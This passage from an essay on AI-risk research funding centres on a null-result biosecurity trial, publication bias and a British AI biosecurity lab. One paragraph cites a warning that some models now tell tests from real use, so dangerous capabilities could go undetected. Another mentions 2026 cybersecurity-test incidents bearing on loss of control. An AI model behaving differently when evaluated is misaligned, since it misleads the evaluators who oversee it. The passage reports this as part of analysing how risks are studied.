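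In the allocation model from the second section, a fall in the forecast from 0.3% to 0.2% would cut biology's share from 50% to 40% if another risk had started with equal weight. The forecast covers outbreaks with any human cause, including laboratory accidents unrelated to AI, so it is only a rough guide to AI risk. Funding did not fall with the forecast. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants more than doubled in 2026. That October, OpenAI and Anthropic committed up to £200 million in model credits and other support to the British government's new £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab.

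The British lab is a poor test of the loop because the government's statement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, presents the lab as protection against biological threats in general. That protection would be worth having even if chatbots never helped novices.

After the trial's null result, one of its authors, writing for METR (2026), concluded that researchers should run such trials about every six months and wanted much harder studies of whether AI helps expert teams. A positive result would surely have led to a proposal for more tests too. By August 2026 Active Site was considering work on experts and biological design software, according to MATS's *Active Site*.

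There are legitimate reasons for this. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so its evidence was becoming outdated before anyone had analysed it. A finding that a model is dangerous usually applies to its successors too, but a finding that it is harmless may not. Other evidence also conflicted with the trial's result. In a separate study, done on computers rather than in a laboratory, Scale AI reported that novices with language models consistently outperformed a group limited to internet search, and beat trained experts on several benchmarks.

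Explanations of the null result can also revive concern. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI had often given incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* for November 2026. Better chatbots might have made little difference if hands-on skill had been the only obstacle, but developers are trying hard to fix wrong advice.

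### Results that nobody publishes

Unpublished null results would make the loop worse. Suppose AI gives no help with some dangerous task, and researchers run 20 trials, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one trial will appear to show that AI helps. If the researchers publish only that one, readers won't see the 19 that found no help. Forty trials would produce two false positives on average, so the published evidence of a nonexistent risk would grow in proportion to spending. Readers couldn't correct for this, because they wouldn't know how many trials had been run.

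Preregistering studies is the usual protection, and Hong and colleagues did so. Companies and institutes rarely preregister their tests of models, and nobody seems to have counted their unpublished null results.

In biology, secrecy may distort the record in the opposite direction, by making public evidence understate what testers know about misuse. When the Frontier Model Forum announced the trial, it said an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would decide whether and when to release the results. The board approved publishing the null result, but it might have delayed or withheld a finding that chatbots greatly help people make viruses. Two of the funders each had a representative on the board. SecureBio keeps several of its newer benchmarks private, and another test the AI Safety Fund paid for, on bacterial threats, was still awaiting a review of whether publishing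 it would be dangerous.

A null result can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because some models now distinguish tests from real use. More spending on the same tests would not solve this and could produce many reassuring results about a dangerous model.

Findings also depend on what testers examine. Because of the 2026 incidents during cybersecurity tests, funding for misuse research in effect produced evidence about loss of control. Such spillover weakens the loop in which a category's funding produces the evidence that keeps it funded, but it extends only to risks similar to those being tested, so a hacking exercise will not show whether a model treats job applicants fairly.

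Funding does not reliably lead to academic papers, since the main AI conferences have published very few on catastrophic risks. Much of the evidence on these risks probably reaches funders through preprints, company reports and private briefings, which receive less independent checking.

### Looking harder as a response to early signs

Defenders of the spending on biology can reply that a self-reinforcing loop and a sensible search could produce the same pattern of funding, since a worrying result in a first test is a good reason to run a second. By early 2025, AI models were outperforming virologists on written questions. Researchers did not know whether doing well on these questions meant success in a laboratory, so funders paid for a laboratory trial.

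Gathering the evidence also cost little compared with the possible losses. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test. For an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage, the fall of 0.1 percentage points in the median forecast lowers expected losses by $1 billion. The trial did not prevent those losses, but it gave governments better information for deciding how much to spend on preventing them.

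Funding research on a risk is a sensible search rather than a self-perpetuating loop if funders pay for tests that could show the concern to be exaggerated, and spend less on the risk when such tests keep finding nothing. The biology funders clearly paid for such tests. After one underpowered trial, it is too early to judge whether they would spend less if tests kept finding nothing, and no funder seems to have announced what result would lead it to cut its budget.

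Parry and colleagues came closest to setting such a condition, though for risk estimates rather than budgets. When they asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. But respondents expected a lower success rate with AI, with a median forecast of 7% in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. If these forecasts are right, trials every six months would mostly find small effects, and the case for running them would depend on the chance that the forecasts are too low. They may well be, since AI has often improved on benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted.

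The defence also assumes that someone has already looked for early signs of each risk. Biology had early signs because companies and donors had paid for tests that could reveal them. Far fewer tests could have revealed harm to people's mental skills from chatbots, a subject that almost none of the technical papers published in 2025 covered. A funder who waits for early signs before spending will therefore tend to miss risks that no one has examined. Setting aside a minimum for every category would fix this, but reserving just 1% of a budget for each of the 24 risks in the MIT repository would take up almost a quarter of it.
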